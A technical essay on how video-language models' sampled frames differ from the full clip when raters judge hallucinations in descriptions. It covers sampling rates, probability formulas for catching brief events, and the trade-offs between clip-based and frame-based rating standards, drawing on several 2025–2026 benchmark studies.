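# Temporal indeterminacy in video descriptions: sampled frames, action boundaries and implied causation

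## What video models see and what raters are asked to judge

A video-language model takes a video and a written request and produces text, such as a description, a summary or an answer to a question. Researchers use "hallucination" for anything in the text that the video does not support. *MultiToP* (Gao, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to responses "not faithfully supported by the input video", and *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) applies it to content that "misaligns with observable video evidence". Counting hallucinations, or training a model to produce fewer of them, requires marking the wrong claims in the text. A person who has watched the whole video often does this marking.

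The model usually has not seen the whole video. It received a set of still pictures taken from it, perhaps eight, perhaps several hundred. Neither definition makes this distinction, since "the input video" could mean the file the user supplied or the pictures the model received. Below, "the clip" means the complete video as the rater watches it, and "the sampled frames" means the stills the model received. A claim is true in the clip if the complete video confirms it. It is supported by the frames if a careful viewer could establish it from the stills alone. Many claims pass both tests or fail both, but claims about what happened, when and why can pass only one, or can remain unsettled however closely someone looks. Such a claim is indeterminate when the stated evidence, or the meaning of its words, leaves it neither true nor false.

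### From clip to tokens

*The Escalator Problem* (Zhang, 2025) describes how video models usually process a clip. Software samples a small fraction of the frames and cuts each one into small square patches. A visual encoder turns the patches into vectors of numbers, called visual tokens, which the language model combines with the user's request to generate text one token at a time. Zhang argues that the first step discards whatever happened between the sampled frames, and no later stage can recover it. For example, an escalator's steps look nearly identical in every still, so its direction of travel is visible only in the change from one moment to the next. The position paper offers a few demonstrations rather than a measured failure rate, but its argument about lost information does not depend on the demonstrations.

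A model can still guess, and a good guess reads the same as an observation. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) reports that between 42 and 65 per cent of the correct answers checked in video question-answering systems could be unsupported by the video.

There are two common ways to pick the frames. One is to take a fixed number, spread evenly over the clip, so the sampling interval (the time between neighbouring frames, written Δ) grows with the clip's length. The other is to take frames at a fixed rate, which keeps Δ constant unless the number of frames exceeds a cap, the frame budget, and the software thins them out. *VideoNet* (2026), a dataset for recognising actions, uses both methods, with at most 48 evenly spaced frames for the open model InternVL3.5 and one frame per second, up to 256 frames, for GPT-5.4. A model may therefore receive fewer frames per second than the developer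 requested. *NEST* (2026), a study of full-length films, describes a case in which preprocessing cut a request for one frame per second to 768 frames for the whole film, or roughly one every seven or eight seconds.

Frame budgets exist because each frame uses many tokens. According to Google's *Video understanding*, the developer documentation for its Gemini models, a frame takes up 66 tokens at low resolution and 258 otherwise. At one frame per second and the higher figure, an hour of video comes to about 930,000 tokens, excluding audio, and Google gives an hour as the limit for a model that can hold a million tokens. Earlier budgets were much smaller; *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) lists models that took 32, 20 or 8 frames per clip. Google still warns that fast action may lose detail at its default of one frame per second.

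Still frames do not carry the times at which they were taken, so developers often add them as text. The Qwen team, in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), puts a text timestamp in seconds before each group of frames. *TimeLens* (2025) compares this kind of labelling with printing the time in red on the frame and with listing all the times once in the prompt. All three methods give the model the time of each frame but not the time an event began. If an event began between two frames, the labels can at most show that it started between those two times.

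The clip and the model's input can also differ in sound. Gemini models process the soundtrack along with the frames, but many others receive only the frames, so a rater who hears a crash off screen has evidence that those models lack. In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026), access to audio had an effect an order of magnitude larger than that of a larger frame budget.

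Some newer systems vary Δ within a clip. In what Google calls agentic processing, the model loads stretches of the video on demand and adjusts the frame rate as it goes, according to the question. Two questions about the same clip can therefore lead to different sets of frames.

### What the rater does

The rating task in *VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is close to the standard one. Five models wrote detailed captions for 500 videos, which ran from 4 seconds to 90 minutes, and raters checked the captions against the videos sentence by sentence, about 64,000 sentences in all. They marked each sentence Correct, Incorrect or Unknown. In a second pass, raters picked out the wrong words in the incorrect sentences and assigned each error to one of ten kinds. Five of these concern time: action, order, causality, frequency and change of state. On average, 24 per cent of the sentences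 in a caption were incorrect for the best model and 45 per cent for the worst.

The raters in that study had the whole of each video, but one of the five models received at most 32 frames per video, according to the captioning settings that Kim and colleagues list. For a 90-minute video, that is one frame about every 170 seconds. The raters also often disagreed with each other. Pairs of marks on the same sentence matched 76 per cent of the time, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 (a measure that discounts agreement expected by chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement). Kim and colleagues call this moderate, and they settled the disputed cases themselves. They also concede that checking dense captions involves some unavoidable ambiguity, "especially for complex temporal events".

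"The cat knocked the cup off the table and it shattered" makes at least three claims, and a single rating for the whole sentence doesn't show which of them failed. Many projects therefore split sentences into smaller units called atomic facts or atomic claims. The annotators in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) replaced pronouns with what they referred to, removed phrases such as "the video shows", and broke up compound sentences. This produced an average of 25.6 facts per response. The splitting took about 36 seconds per sentence, even with a list already drafted by a model, and reaching consensus took another 48 seconds.

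Besides the labour, splitting has a drawback that mostly affects temporal claims. Sentences often express order and cause through connecting words like "then", "until" and "so", which splitting can remove. If the sentence about the cat is split into "the cat touched the cup" and "the cup shattered", both pieces may be true, but the connection that a reader would have taken from the original goes unchecked. Kim and colleagues have categories for errors of order and causality. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also uses ten categories, including lighting, camera work and visible text, but none for order or cause.

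In evaluation, the finished marks become a score, such as the share of sentences that are wrong. In training, they become a reward, either directly or through a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score new outputs. Gao and colleagues' system uses the marks directly as a reward, but they come from another model instead of a human rater, and that model also works from sampled frames. It marks each claim as supported, conflicting or uncertain, and the basic precision score is the number of supported claims divided by the total. A caption with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.8, whether the other two are false or impossible to decide.

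That is one of several ways to handle an undecided claim. Kim and colleagues drop their Unknown sentences from the benchmark. Chen and colleagues, who test automatic hallucination detectors, reduce each detector's decision to either "supports" or "rejects". So the same claim could be dropped from one dataset, receive no credit in a second and count as either true or false in a third. None of these methods records why the claim was undecided, although the reason determines what can be done about it.

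### Three sources of indeterminacy

In an invented example, a 12-second clip shows a cat and a cup on a table. The model receives a frame every 2 seconds from 0 s, six in all, with the last at 10 s. At 6 s the cat stands beside the cup. Between 6.2 and 6.5 s its paw pushes the cup. At 8 s the cup lies broken on the floor. A model might make any of the following four claims about this clip, though probably not all in the same description.

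| Claim | Judged by the clip | Judged by the six frames |
|---|---|---|
| The cup fell | True | Very likely, though no frame shows it falling |
| The cat pushed it | True | Plausible, but not established |
| The push began at 6 s | Depends on what counts as the beginning, and on how exact "6 s" is | Not established; no frame shows a push |
| The cat never touched the cup | False | Neither contradicted nor established |

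*Some claims can be checked against the clip but not against the frames.* The second and fourth claims both raise this problem. "The cat pushed it" is true, but the model had no way to know it. "The cat never touched the cup" is false, yet it fits all six frames the model received, because the contact happened between frames in the twelve-second clip. A rater with the clip will mark the first correct and the second a hallucination, although the frames justified neither claim. "The cup fell" is a milder case. A cup that stands on a table in one frame and lies in pieces on the floor two seconds later has almost certainly fallen, but a strict rater could object that someone might have thrown it. Whether raters should judge such claims by the clip or by the frames remains disputed, with serious arguments on each side.

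More frames, or better placed ones, would fix this. The push lasts only 0.3 seconds, so doubling the rate to one frame per second, which adds a frame at 7 s, still misses it. Four frames per second would catch it at 6.25 s and 6.5 s.

A model may still misdescribe a moment even when its sampled frames show it. *DataVista* (2026), a test on videos built around charts and data, found that going from 8 frames to 32 raised average accuracy by 11.6 percentage points on basic reading questions, but by only 4.7 and 2.1 points on two harder levels that require temporal reasoning and an understanding of the narrative. Kim and colleagues raised one model's sampling rate from 1 to 10 frames per second and found no consistent gain in its ability to spot false sentences. Both results measure how well models use frames. A careful viewer could clearly establish more with an extra frame that shows a paw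 on a cup.

*The words have no sharp boundary, even with every frame.* "The push began at 6 s" would be hard to judge even in slow motion. A push might begin when the paw leaves the table, when it meets the cup or when the cup starts to move. The example's time of 6.2 s assumes the push begins at contact. Even then, the claim is true if times are rounded to whole seconds but false if they are given in tenths. More frames would locate each possible beginning more exactly, but raters would still need a convention, agreed before they start, for which moment counts and how large an error to tolerate. (The claim also suffers from the first problem. The frames bracket the push between 6 and 8 s at best, and a model that writes "6 s" may be repeating the time label of the last frame before the change.) Verbs of motion raise the same difficulty. Kim and colleagues illustrate an action error with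 a caption that describes a walking person as running, which is easy to mark, but the same caption would be harder to mark if the person were jogging.

*The clip itself does not settle the claim.* This usually happens with claims about causes and intentions. Of the four claims, "the cat pushed it" comes closest to this case, because "pushed" reports a cause as well as a movement. In the clip as described, the paw is against the cup and the cup moves with it, and few raters would ask for more evidence. But some readers will take "pushed" to imply a purpose, which the clip does not show. If the cat's body hid its paw from the camera, the complete clip would show only a cat, a cup and a fall, which is compatible with a push, a knock from the tail or a jolt to the table. Neither a higher frame rate nor a definition of "push" would resolve this, but the claim could be weakened to one that the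 clip supports, such as "the cup fell while the cat was standing next to it".

The remedies are not interchangeable, and the wrong one can do harm. If a rater weakens "the cat pushed it" in the original scene, which plainly shows the push, the description loses a true and useful detail. A single "uncertain" mark doesn't show which remedy to apply. Gao and colleagues list occlusion, blur, events outside the picture and insufficient information as grounds for that mark. These are all shortages of evidence, and the list does not include words with vague boundaries. To tell the cases apart, a rater can start with the complete clip. If the clip settles the claim, the only remaining doubt is about what the sampled frames show. If it does not, the rater can ask whether two people who agreed on everything visible in the clip, down to the position of the paw at each instant, might still disagree about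 the claim, and why. They need a convention if they would disagree about what a word covers, but the claim has to be weakened if they would disagree about something the camera never recorded.

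## Finding out which frames the model saw and what they show

To find out whether the sampled frames are enough to confirm or refute a claim, someone has to recover the times of the frames that reached the model, compare them with the time of the event, and then look at the frames. Looking at the frames takes the most work, but the first two steps cannot replace it.

### Recovering the timestamps

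Developers can easily find out which frames a model saw if they extract the frames themselves, because the program that sends the request can save each frame with its timestamp. A model that accepts only stills has no default sampling rate to look up. In *Animation2Code*, Ji, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stills taken twice a second, while Gemini and Qwen3-VL could take the video file itself.

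Frame times should be saved at the last stage before the request, after any thinning to fit the frame budget. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about very brief events, gave most models that received stills a budget of 64 frames at 1 frame per second and 128 at higher rates. GPT-5.4 always had a budget of 50. At a nominal 8 frames per second, a five-minute video produces 2,400 candidate frames. Thinning these evenly to 128 leaves one every 2.3 seconds, so a log that records only "8 frames per second" overstates the true rate almost nineteenfold. Short clips are affected too, since at 8 frames per second the 128-frame cap takes effect at 16 seconds and the 50-frame cap just above 6. Thinning can also leave uneven gaps. If 64 frames are chosen from 300 candidates one second apart, most will be four or five seconds apart, so the log should include each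 frame's time, not just an average.

When the provider samples the frames, developers can usually log only their settings, and a rater has to work out the frame times from those. Gemini's default was still 1 frame per second on 1 September 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a third-party log of changes to Google's documentation. Developers can raise it to as much as 24. On the same date, Google added on-demand agentic processing as an option for three of its Flash models. Nobody can work out from a frame rate which frames an agentic request used. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) reports that the option cut the input from 397,600 tokens per query to 47,700 in one of Google's long-video tests. The model evidently skipped most of what the default would have loaded, and a token count doesn't show which parts.

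The default sampling may also differ from the sampling behind a published score. For most of the tests in *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*, Google took one frame per second and then thinned these to at most 256 frames. A ten-minute video would have had one frame every 2.3 seconds in those tests, compared with one every second at the default rate.

Some interfaces do not report the frame rate or the number of frames. Liu and colleagues tested ByteDance's Seed-2.0 models through their native video interface, and the logs available to them did not show how many frames the models processed or how the software chose them. They then repeated the test with still frames, sampled at 1 per second up to a maximum of 64 per video. Seed-2.0-Pro, which had led the benchmark, fell from 39.6 to 24.0 per cent accuracy, while Seed-2.0-Lite rose from 31.3 to 33.1 per cent. The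 original scores therefore reflect how the provider handles video as well as how well the model reads it. A rater who finds a false claim in output from such an interface cannot tell whether the model misread a frame or guessed at a moment missing from the frames it received.

A frame rate in the request does not prove that the software used it. APIYI, which resells access to models, states in its documentation that its interface applies a requested frame rate for Seed but ignores it for Qwen and Kimi. The model makers' own interfaces may behave differently.

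| Model and interface | Who chooses the frames | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, default processing | Google, by a fixed rule | 1 per second; developers can set up to 24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, agentic option | The model, according to the question | Varies within the clip |
| GPT-5.4, stills | The developer | No default; at most 50 frames in the tests by Liu and colleagues |
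| Claude Sonnet 4.6, stills | The developer | No default; 2 per second in the tests by Ji and colleagues |
| Seed-2.0, native video | ByteDance | Not visible in the logs of Liu and colleagues |

If the frames are unknown, the log should record them as unknown rather than include a guess. Developers who need to know which frames the model saw can extract them from the video and send them as images, but the Seed results show that this can change the model's answers. The labels would then describe how the model responds to still images, although users may be giving it video.

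### The chance that a frame falls inside an event

Before anyone has logged the frame times, or while a developer is still choosing a frame rate, a short calculation gives the chance that the frames miss an event. It assumes that the frames are evenly spaced from a random starting point, so the event is equally likely to begin anywhere between two frames.

Let d be the length of the event, Δ the sampling interval, and x the delay from the start of the event to the next frame. The delay can take any value between 0 and Δ with equal probability. At least one frame falls inside the event if x is no longer than d. At least two do if x + Δ is no longer than d, because the second frame arrives one interval after the first. This gives:

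P(at least one frame) = min(1, d/Δ)

P(at least two frames) = max(0, min(1, d/Δ − 1))

Both formulas depend only on the coverage ratio, d/Δ. When the ratio is below 1, it equals the chance that one sampled frame falls within the movement, and a second frame cannot. At 1.5, one frame is certain to fall within it and there is an even chance of a second. From 2 upwards, at least two are certain. The second formula matters because a single still often cannot show a change. A picture of a hand on a half-open door fits both opening and closing, and telling them apart usually takes two pictures from the movement.

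The table applies the formulas to the cat's push from the earlier example and to an event lasting 0.54 seconds, the median for the *Moment-Video* events that annotators timed.

| Event | Sampling | d/Δ | At least one frame | At least two frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's push, 0.3 s | One frame every 2 s | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.54 s | 1 frame per second | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.54 s | 8 frames per second | 4.32 | 1 | 1 |
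| 0.54 s | 64 frames over 5 minutes (Δ ≈ 4.7 s) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows could come from the same request for 1 frame per second. On a five-minute video, a cap of 64 frames lowers the chance that a frame falls within the event from just over a half to about one in nine. A developer needs about 1.9 frames per second to guarantee one frame in a 0.54-second event, and about 3.7 to guarantee two. For the cat's push, the rates are 3.3 and 6.7 frames per second.

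The 0.15 probability is for a push of that length at an unknown moment, so it no longer matters once the frame times are in the log. In the example, the log would show that the frames missed the push.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, provide a rough check on the first formula. They inserted foreign images into videos for roughly 0.21 to 0.29 seconds and sampled one frame every two seconds. The formula predicts that a sampled frame will hit the insert in 10 to 15 per cent of the videos, and they measured 11.2 per cent in both sets with inserts of this length. However, they allowed a tolerance around each insert when counting hits, so the match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks. The tolerance would matter more for shorter inserts, and for those of about 0.1 seconds the formula predicts 5 per cent but they measured 10.

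Descriptions often depend on several events. The chance of catching them all is not generally the product of the separate chances, because the events share one row of frames rather than each having its own, independently placed frames. Suppose a man claps twice, each clap lasts half a second, and the frames are one second apart. Each clap has a 0.5 chance of being caught, so multiplying gives 0.25 for both. But if the second clap starts exactly one second after the first, any row of frames that catches one also catches the other, and the true chance is 0.5. If it starts a second and a half after the first, a row that catches one misses the other, and the chance is 0.

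For two events with separate chances p and q, the joint chance can lie anywhere between max(0, p + q − 1) and the smaller of p and q, depending on how the gap between the events lines up with Δ. The product pq is right only as an average over many clips in which every alignment is equally common. It is least reliable for regular movements such as hammering, skipping or waving, which people also like to count. The problem arises often in *Moment-Video*, where 151 of the 300 questions with timed events depended on two or more events.

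Neither formula applies when software chooses frames by their content. Zhao and colleagues built a sampler that divides a video into shots and takes one typical and one unusual frame from each. With the same number of frames, it caught 84.7 per cent of the images they had inserted, against 12.9 per cent for even spacing. Inserted images are unusual by design, though, and ordinary events may not stand out in this way. Liu and colleagues tried two methods that choose frames for their relevance to the question. With 64 frames per video, even spacing covered 582 of 609 events, while the two methods covered 567 and about 560. Only a log of the sampler's choices can show what it caught in a particular clip.

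### Looking at the frames

A frame whose timestamp falls inside an event may not show the event. The hand may be blurred, hidden behind the body or only a few pixels wide. In the first instant of a push, the paw may look just as it did at rest. Even a sharp picture of the contact may not show which way the paw was moving. A claim that the cat pushed the cup twice needs evidence of both pushes. Liu and colleagues compared timestamps with pictures and found frames that did not clearly show the event, sets of frames that left out a required repetition, and sets that lost the movement or change of state needed to answer the question.

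Liu and colleagues' audit is the most direct evidence on how often sampled frames contain what a claim requires. *Moment-Video* has 1,000 videos, half of them no longer than about 8 seconds, with one question each. The answer always depends on something brief, such as which link someone clicked or how many times a volleyball player hit the ball. For 300 of the questions, chosen to cover all the subjects and question types, annotators marked the start and end of every event needed for the answer. Of the 609 intervals they marked, 87.7 per cent lasted a second or less. Liu and colleagues then worked out which frames five models had received. Two people inspected those frames alongside the question and the correct answer, and rated the evidence for each question as Full (enough to answer), Partial (some of what was needed) or Miss (none of it).

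| Model | Events visible in the frames, at 1 and at 8 frames per second | Questions rated Full, out of 300 | Model's accuracy on the Full questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.7%, 90.0% | 65, 253 | 38.5%, 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.3%, 97.4% | 69, 291 | 34.8%, 27.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 44.3%, 97.4% | 69, 291 | 31.9%, 31.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 44.3%, 94.3% | 69, 278 | 29.0%, 25.5% |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 44.3%, 94.3% | 69, 278 | 30.4%, 21.2% |

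At 1 frame per second, less than half of the events were visible, and fewer than a quarter of the questions had sufficient evidence. The formula gives 54 per cent for an event of median length, somewhat more than the reviewers saw. The comparison is rough because event lengths vary, but frame caps on the longer videos and frames that fall within an event without showing it would both lower the share of visible events. At 8 frames per second, the four open models had nearly complete evidence. GPT-5.4 had less, presumably because of its 50-frame cap.

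More surprisingly, the last column shows that no model answered more than 39 per cent of the questions correctly even when the reviewers judged the evidence sufficient. Accuracy falls slightly from 1 to 8 frames per second, but the Full group at the higher rate contains some 190 to 220 additional questions, which may be harder, so the fall does not mean that extra frames did harm. In another test, three of the open models received every frame of the video for 43 questions and answered only 9, 5 and 13 correctly. A false claim about a brief event may therefore come from missing evidence or from a failure to use evidence that was there, and only inspecting the frames can show which. The models also answered roughly a fifth of the Miss questions correctly at 1 frame per second, so a correct answer does not prove that the frames contained the evidence.

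The audit may make the frames look more informative than they were. The reviewers knew the correct answers, and someone who has just read that the player hit the ball four times may find four hits in pictures that would have left a fresh viewer unsure. Liu and colleagues also do not report how often the two reviewers agreed. People answered 84.3 per cent of the questions in a separate test, but they watched the complete videos. Nobody answered from the sampled frames alone, which would have been the fairest comparison with the models. Hindsight probably does not explain the whole gap between the 97 per cent of questions with sufficient evidence and the 32 per cent answered correctly, but it could explain part of it.

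A project that inspects frames for labelling can avoid the hindsight problem by having reviewers describe the events before they see the claim. The reviewers should see the images in order, with their times and at the resolution the model received, because sharper images could lead them to credit the model with evidence it didn't have. Tech Dev Notes records that Gemini has separate settings for the detail of each frame and for which parts of the video it loads, so a log needs both.

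*Moment-Video* may also make sampling look more damaging than it is for ordinary descriptions, because its makers removed questions that a viewer could answer without seeing the event. In one video game clip, an ammunition counter dropped from 30 to 27, revealing that the character had thrown three blades, so the annotators masked the counter. A model describing the unmasked clip could have reported the three throws with good reason, even if every throw fell between sampled frames. Reviewers judging descriptions therefore have to look at the frames before and after an event as well as those within it, because the surrounding frames may contain indirect evidence, such as a changed counter or the broken cup on the floor.

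### What a higher frame rate buys

Liu and colleagues found that a higher sampling rate helps some models more than others, which suggests that missing frames are not the only problem. The score for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro rose from 26.9 per cent at 1 frame per second to 38.3 at 5, then slipped to 36.6 at 16. Qwen3.5-27B gained less than two points over the same range, from 24.1 to 25.7. These comparisons don't fully separate the effect of the rate from that of the cap on total frames, which for Qwen doubled from 64 to 128 at rates above 1 frame per second. A cleaner comparison uses only videos short enough to fit within the cap at both rates. On those, going from 1 to 8 frames per second raised GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points and Qwen3.6-27B's by 7.5, left Qwen3.5-27B's almost unchanged and lowered InternVL3.5-30B-A3B's by 2.5.

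Ji and colleagues found even less benefit from higher frame rates in a different task. Their models watched short web animations and wrote code to reproduce them, and a program scored how closely the movement matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Sampling at 16 frames per second instead of 2 raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.30 to 0.32, and sampling at 24 instead of 2 raised Qwen3-VL-8B's from 0.23 to 0.24. The models had to write working code as well as perceive the movement, so the low scores don't measure perception alone.

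People also lose information when the frame rate drops. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss in an extreme case, using clips of black-and-white noise that hide words, objects and moving scenes. Each frame looks random, and the shape appears only because the dots inside it move differently from the dots around it. Three people watched 120 of these clips at five frame rates.

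| Frames per second | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips identified correctly | 0% | 12.8% | 59.4% | 95.0% | 95.6% |

At 10 frames per second, in the middle of the range, the viewers recognised 80 per cent of the objects but only 36 per cent of the words. The study had only three viewers and used artificial clips, so it can't establish a general threshold. Ordinary frames also show objects and postures that noise does not. In *Moment-Video*, 8 frames per second was enough for over nine in ten questions when the cap was 128 frames. The two studies suggest that no single rate is safe for every kind of claim. When the evidence is only in the movement, as with the direction of an escalator, even 10 frames per second may be too few.

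The four models in the same test, all from 2025 or earlier, identified nothing at any frame rate. Yet when Upadhyay and colleagues used a standard motion-detection program to find the edges of the moving regions and drew them onto the frames, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0 to 59.1 per cent. The information was present only in the differences between frames. The people in the study saw the frames played in sequence. A reviewer judging what the stills can establish may miss a movement when the frames are side by side on a page, even if it would be obvious when flipping through them in place. The reviewer's instructions should therefore specify how to view the frames.

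### Comparing clips of different lengths

When every clip is sampled at the same number of frames, longer clips have wider gaps between frames, and a comparison between clips can end up measuring the gaps. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?*, found this in a test where models had to choose the order in which a named character changes outfits in a television episode. Three open models received 16 evenly spaced frames per episode, whatever its length. The researchers then replaced those frames with one from each period in which annotators had marked an outfit, so that every outfit appeared at least once.

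| Series | Episode length | Sampling interval | Change in accuracy with targeted frames: InternVL2, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT-Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 19 minutes | 73 s | −3.9, −3.1, 0 points |
| *Friends* | 25 minutes | 92 s | +1.5, +7.2, +1.2 points |
| *Castle* | 41 minutes | 155 s | +20.4, +19.3, +9.7 points |

With evenly spaced frames, InternVL2 scored 38.0 per cent on *The Big Bang Theory* and 29.6 on *Castle*. With targeted frames it scored 34.1 and 50.0, so the lower score on *Castle* with evenly spaced frames does not show that it is the harder series. Al-Ratrout and colleagues conclude that evenly spaced frames often missed the relevant periods in the long episodes but seldom in the short ones. The comparison covers only three series, which differ in more than length, but for all three models the gains from targeted frames grow with the interval between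 evenly spaced frames.

However, better frames did not make the models' answers depend more on which character the question named. When the researchers changed only the character's name in the question, the models changed their answer in just 4 to 31 per cent of cases. Doubling the frames from 16 to 32 raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on *The Big Bang Theory* by about 9 points, but did not make it more sensitive to the name. As in the *Moment-Video* audit, supplying the evidence removed one cause of error but left another.

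The same distortion can affect comparisons of hallucination rates. If a model makes more false claims about long clips than about short ones, it may be worse at long clips, or it may have received fewer frames of each event. Reporting Δ with each rate, and d/Δ where someone has timed the events, lets readers judge how much of the difference could come from sampling.

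## Choosing between the full clip and the sampled frames as the standard

A rater can judge a claim by whether it is true in the complete video (the clip standard) or by whether the sampled frames alone justify it (the frame standard). The two standards lead to different marks mainly for events that fall between frames. If a project has not chosen a standard, the marks for these events depend on whether the rater happened to be watching the video or looking at the frames.

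A claim can be true or false in the clip, and supported or unsupported by the frames, which gives four cells. The claims about the cat and the cup fit into them as follows.

| Cell | Example | Clip standard | Frame standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and supported | "The cup fell" | Correct | Correct |
| True but unsupported | "The cat pushed it" | Correct | Depends on strictness |
| False though the frames suggested it | "The cat pushed it", in a different clip with the same frames | Hallucination | Depends on strictness |
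| False and unsupported | "The cat never touched the cup" | Hallucination | Not justified |

The table omits "The push began at 6 s" because whether it is true depends on the convention for when a push begins and how exact the time must be.

The third cell needs a second clip, in which a ball rolls across the table at 7 s, knocks the cup off and leaves the picture before 8 s, while the cat stands by. The six sampled frames are the same as before. "The cat pushed it" is now false, but it is a natural guess from frames that show a cat beside a cup and then a broken cup. Sampled frames cannot establish a false claim about their clip, but they can make one look likely. A strict rater, who requires the frames to establish a claim, will reject "the cat pushed it" for both clips, while a lenient rater, who accepts the most likely reading, will pass it for both. A rater needs the full clip to mark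 the two differently.

A question in *Moment-Video* may be a real case of the third cell. Liu and colleagues asked how the trees in a video were damaged, and the correct answer was lightning. GPT-5.4 answered strong wind during a storm, and Gemini-3.1-Pro answered a tornado. A lightning flash lasts a fraction of a second, and without it, damaged trees under a stormy sky do suggest wind. The two models drew a reasonable but false conclusion if no sampled frame showed the flash, and misread the evidence if one did. Kimi-2.6, which received frames at the same nominal rate, answered lightning, but it could have guessed that, so its answer doesn't establish that the sampled frames included the flash.

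### The case for the clip

People who ask for a description of a video usually want to know what happened in it. If a ball broke the cup but a pet owner reads that the cat did, the description has misled them, and it is false however far apart the sampled frames were. A lenient standard based on the sampled frames would accept this error.

Sampling is also part of the product. A user uploads a file and gets text back, and the provider decides how to process the video. Seed-2.0-Pro's accuracy drops without ByteDance's own video processing, which suggests that a score that ignored this step would leave out much of what the user pays for.

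The argument is weaker when someone other than the provider picks the frames. *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on questions about videos, giving each model 16 evenly spaced frames. If those frames miss an event, the experimenters caused the gap, and the resulting error is little evidence about any product. To check their choice, Yang and colleagues varied the number of frames from 2 to 32 on 500 of the videos and found that 16 already captured most of the gain in accuracy. That is good evidence that 16 frames suit the average question in their set, but they may be too few for questions that depend on half a second of video.

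The clip standard gives developers a reason to improve their frame sampling, but a careless version of the frame standard can reward worse sampling. In the *Moment-Video* audit, reviewers rated the evidence in the frames for 300 questions as Full, Partial or Miss. A benchmark might score models only on the Full questions, because the frames for those contain enough evidence to answer. GPT-5.4 would then score 38.5 per cent at 1 frame per second and 35.6 per cent at 8, so its developer could get a higher score by sending fewer frames. Over all 300 questions, however, the higher rate raised its accuracy from 22.3 to 32.7 per cent. The other four models in the audit also scored lower on Full questions at the higher rate, although three of them answered more questions correctly overall.

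This happens because sending fewer frames removes questions from the test, and the ones that remain may be easier. A benchmark can avoid the problem by counting correct and supported answers as a share of all 300 questions. By that count, GPT-5.4 improves from about 25 answers to about 90. So the argument about incentives rules out only a frame standard that drops unsupported questions.

Descriptions raise a similar problem, because the model's output determines which claims are scored. A model that receives few frames and describes only the furniture will make hardly any unsupported or false claims, so changing the standard does not help. The score also has to reflect what the description leaves out.

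### The case for the frames

A false claim in a free description should count as an error even if missing frames explain it. Raters who check descriptions mostly mark the claims made, and a description can always include fewer claims. In the example, it could have mentioned the fall without giving a cause. It still seems unfair to mark a model down for not having information about what happened between its frames, and the unfairness is greater when the model has to answer a question, as in *Moment-Video*, or when raters also penalise omissions.

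Giving opposite labels to identical input is harder to defend. Suppose the cat pushed the cup in 80% of all the clips that would produce the six frames in the example. If a model always says the cat pushed the cup, a rater with the full clip will mark one in five of these claims as a hallucination, and the model cannot avoid this by reading its frames more carefully. The result of comparing two models on a handful of these clips therefore depends partly on luck.

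Over many clips the luck averages out, and a developer could learn from the labels, but not from the frames, how often this kind of guess is right. The developer could then use that rate to decide whether the model should write "pushed", "probably pushed" or neither. A single label is not enough to make that decision, and this limitation matters most when labels feed directly into training.

The clip standard also counts lucky guesses as correct. "The cat pushed it" gets the same score whether the sampled frames show the paw moving or the model guessed because cats often break cups. A user who sees several correct descriptions may conclude that the model can detect brief events, and then rely on it for a clip in which the obvious guess is wrong. This problem grows with the share of correct descriptions that are guesses.

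### Correct answers without the evidence

In the *Moment-Video* audit, Liu and colleagues report the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B at 1 frame per second separately for the three groups of questions. Multiplying each accuracy by the size of its group gives a rough count of correct answers.

| Evidence in the frames | Questions | Accuracy | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 69 | 34.8% | 24 | 45 |
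| Partial | 114 | 22.8% | 26 | 88 |
| Miss | 117 | 23.9% | 28 | 89 |
| All | 300 | 26.0% | 78 | 222 |

Of the 78 correct answers, 28 (36 per cent) were to questions for which the frames contained none of the evidence needed. Including the Partial questions raises the figure to 54 (69 per cent). For the other four models, the share with none of the evidence was between 34 and 43 per cent. A rater with the full clip would mark all 78 answers correct, while a strict rater with only the frames would accept 24.

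The wrong answers are harder to sort into the four cells. The 45 wrong answers to Full questions belong in the last cell, because the frames were enough to show they were wrong. The other 177 could be reasonable conclusions from misleading frames or inventions. The audit cannot separate these, because the reviewers judged whether the frames supported the correct answer, not whether they suggested the model's answer.

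The model may not have guessed the 28 correct answers without evidence at random, because some questions give part of the answer away. When Liu and colleagues supplied only the question text, Qwen3.6-27B, a close relative of the model in the table, answered 8.0 per cent of the 1,000 questions correctly. It got 25.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions right, but only 2.6 per cent of open-ended ones. The benchmark counts a multiple-choice answer as correct only if the model picks the right option in every shuffled order, so guessing afresh each time would rarely succeed. But a model that consistently prefers one of four options for its wording would be right about a quarter of the time, close to the 25.3 per cent observed. At the overall rate of 8 per cent, a model would answer about nine of the 117 Miss questions correctly from the text alone.

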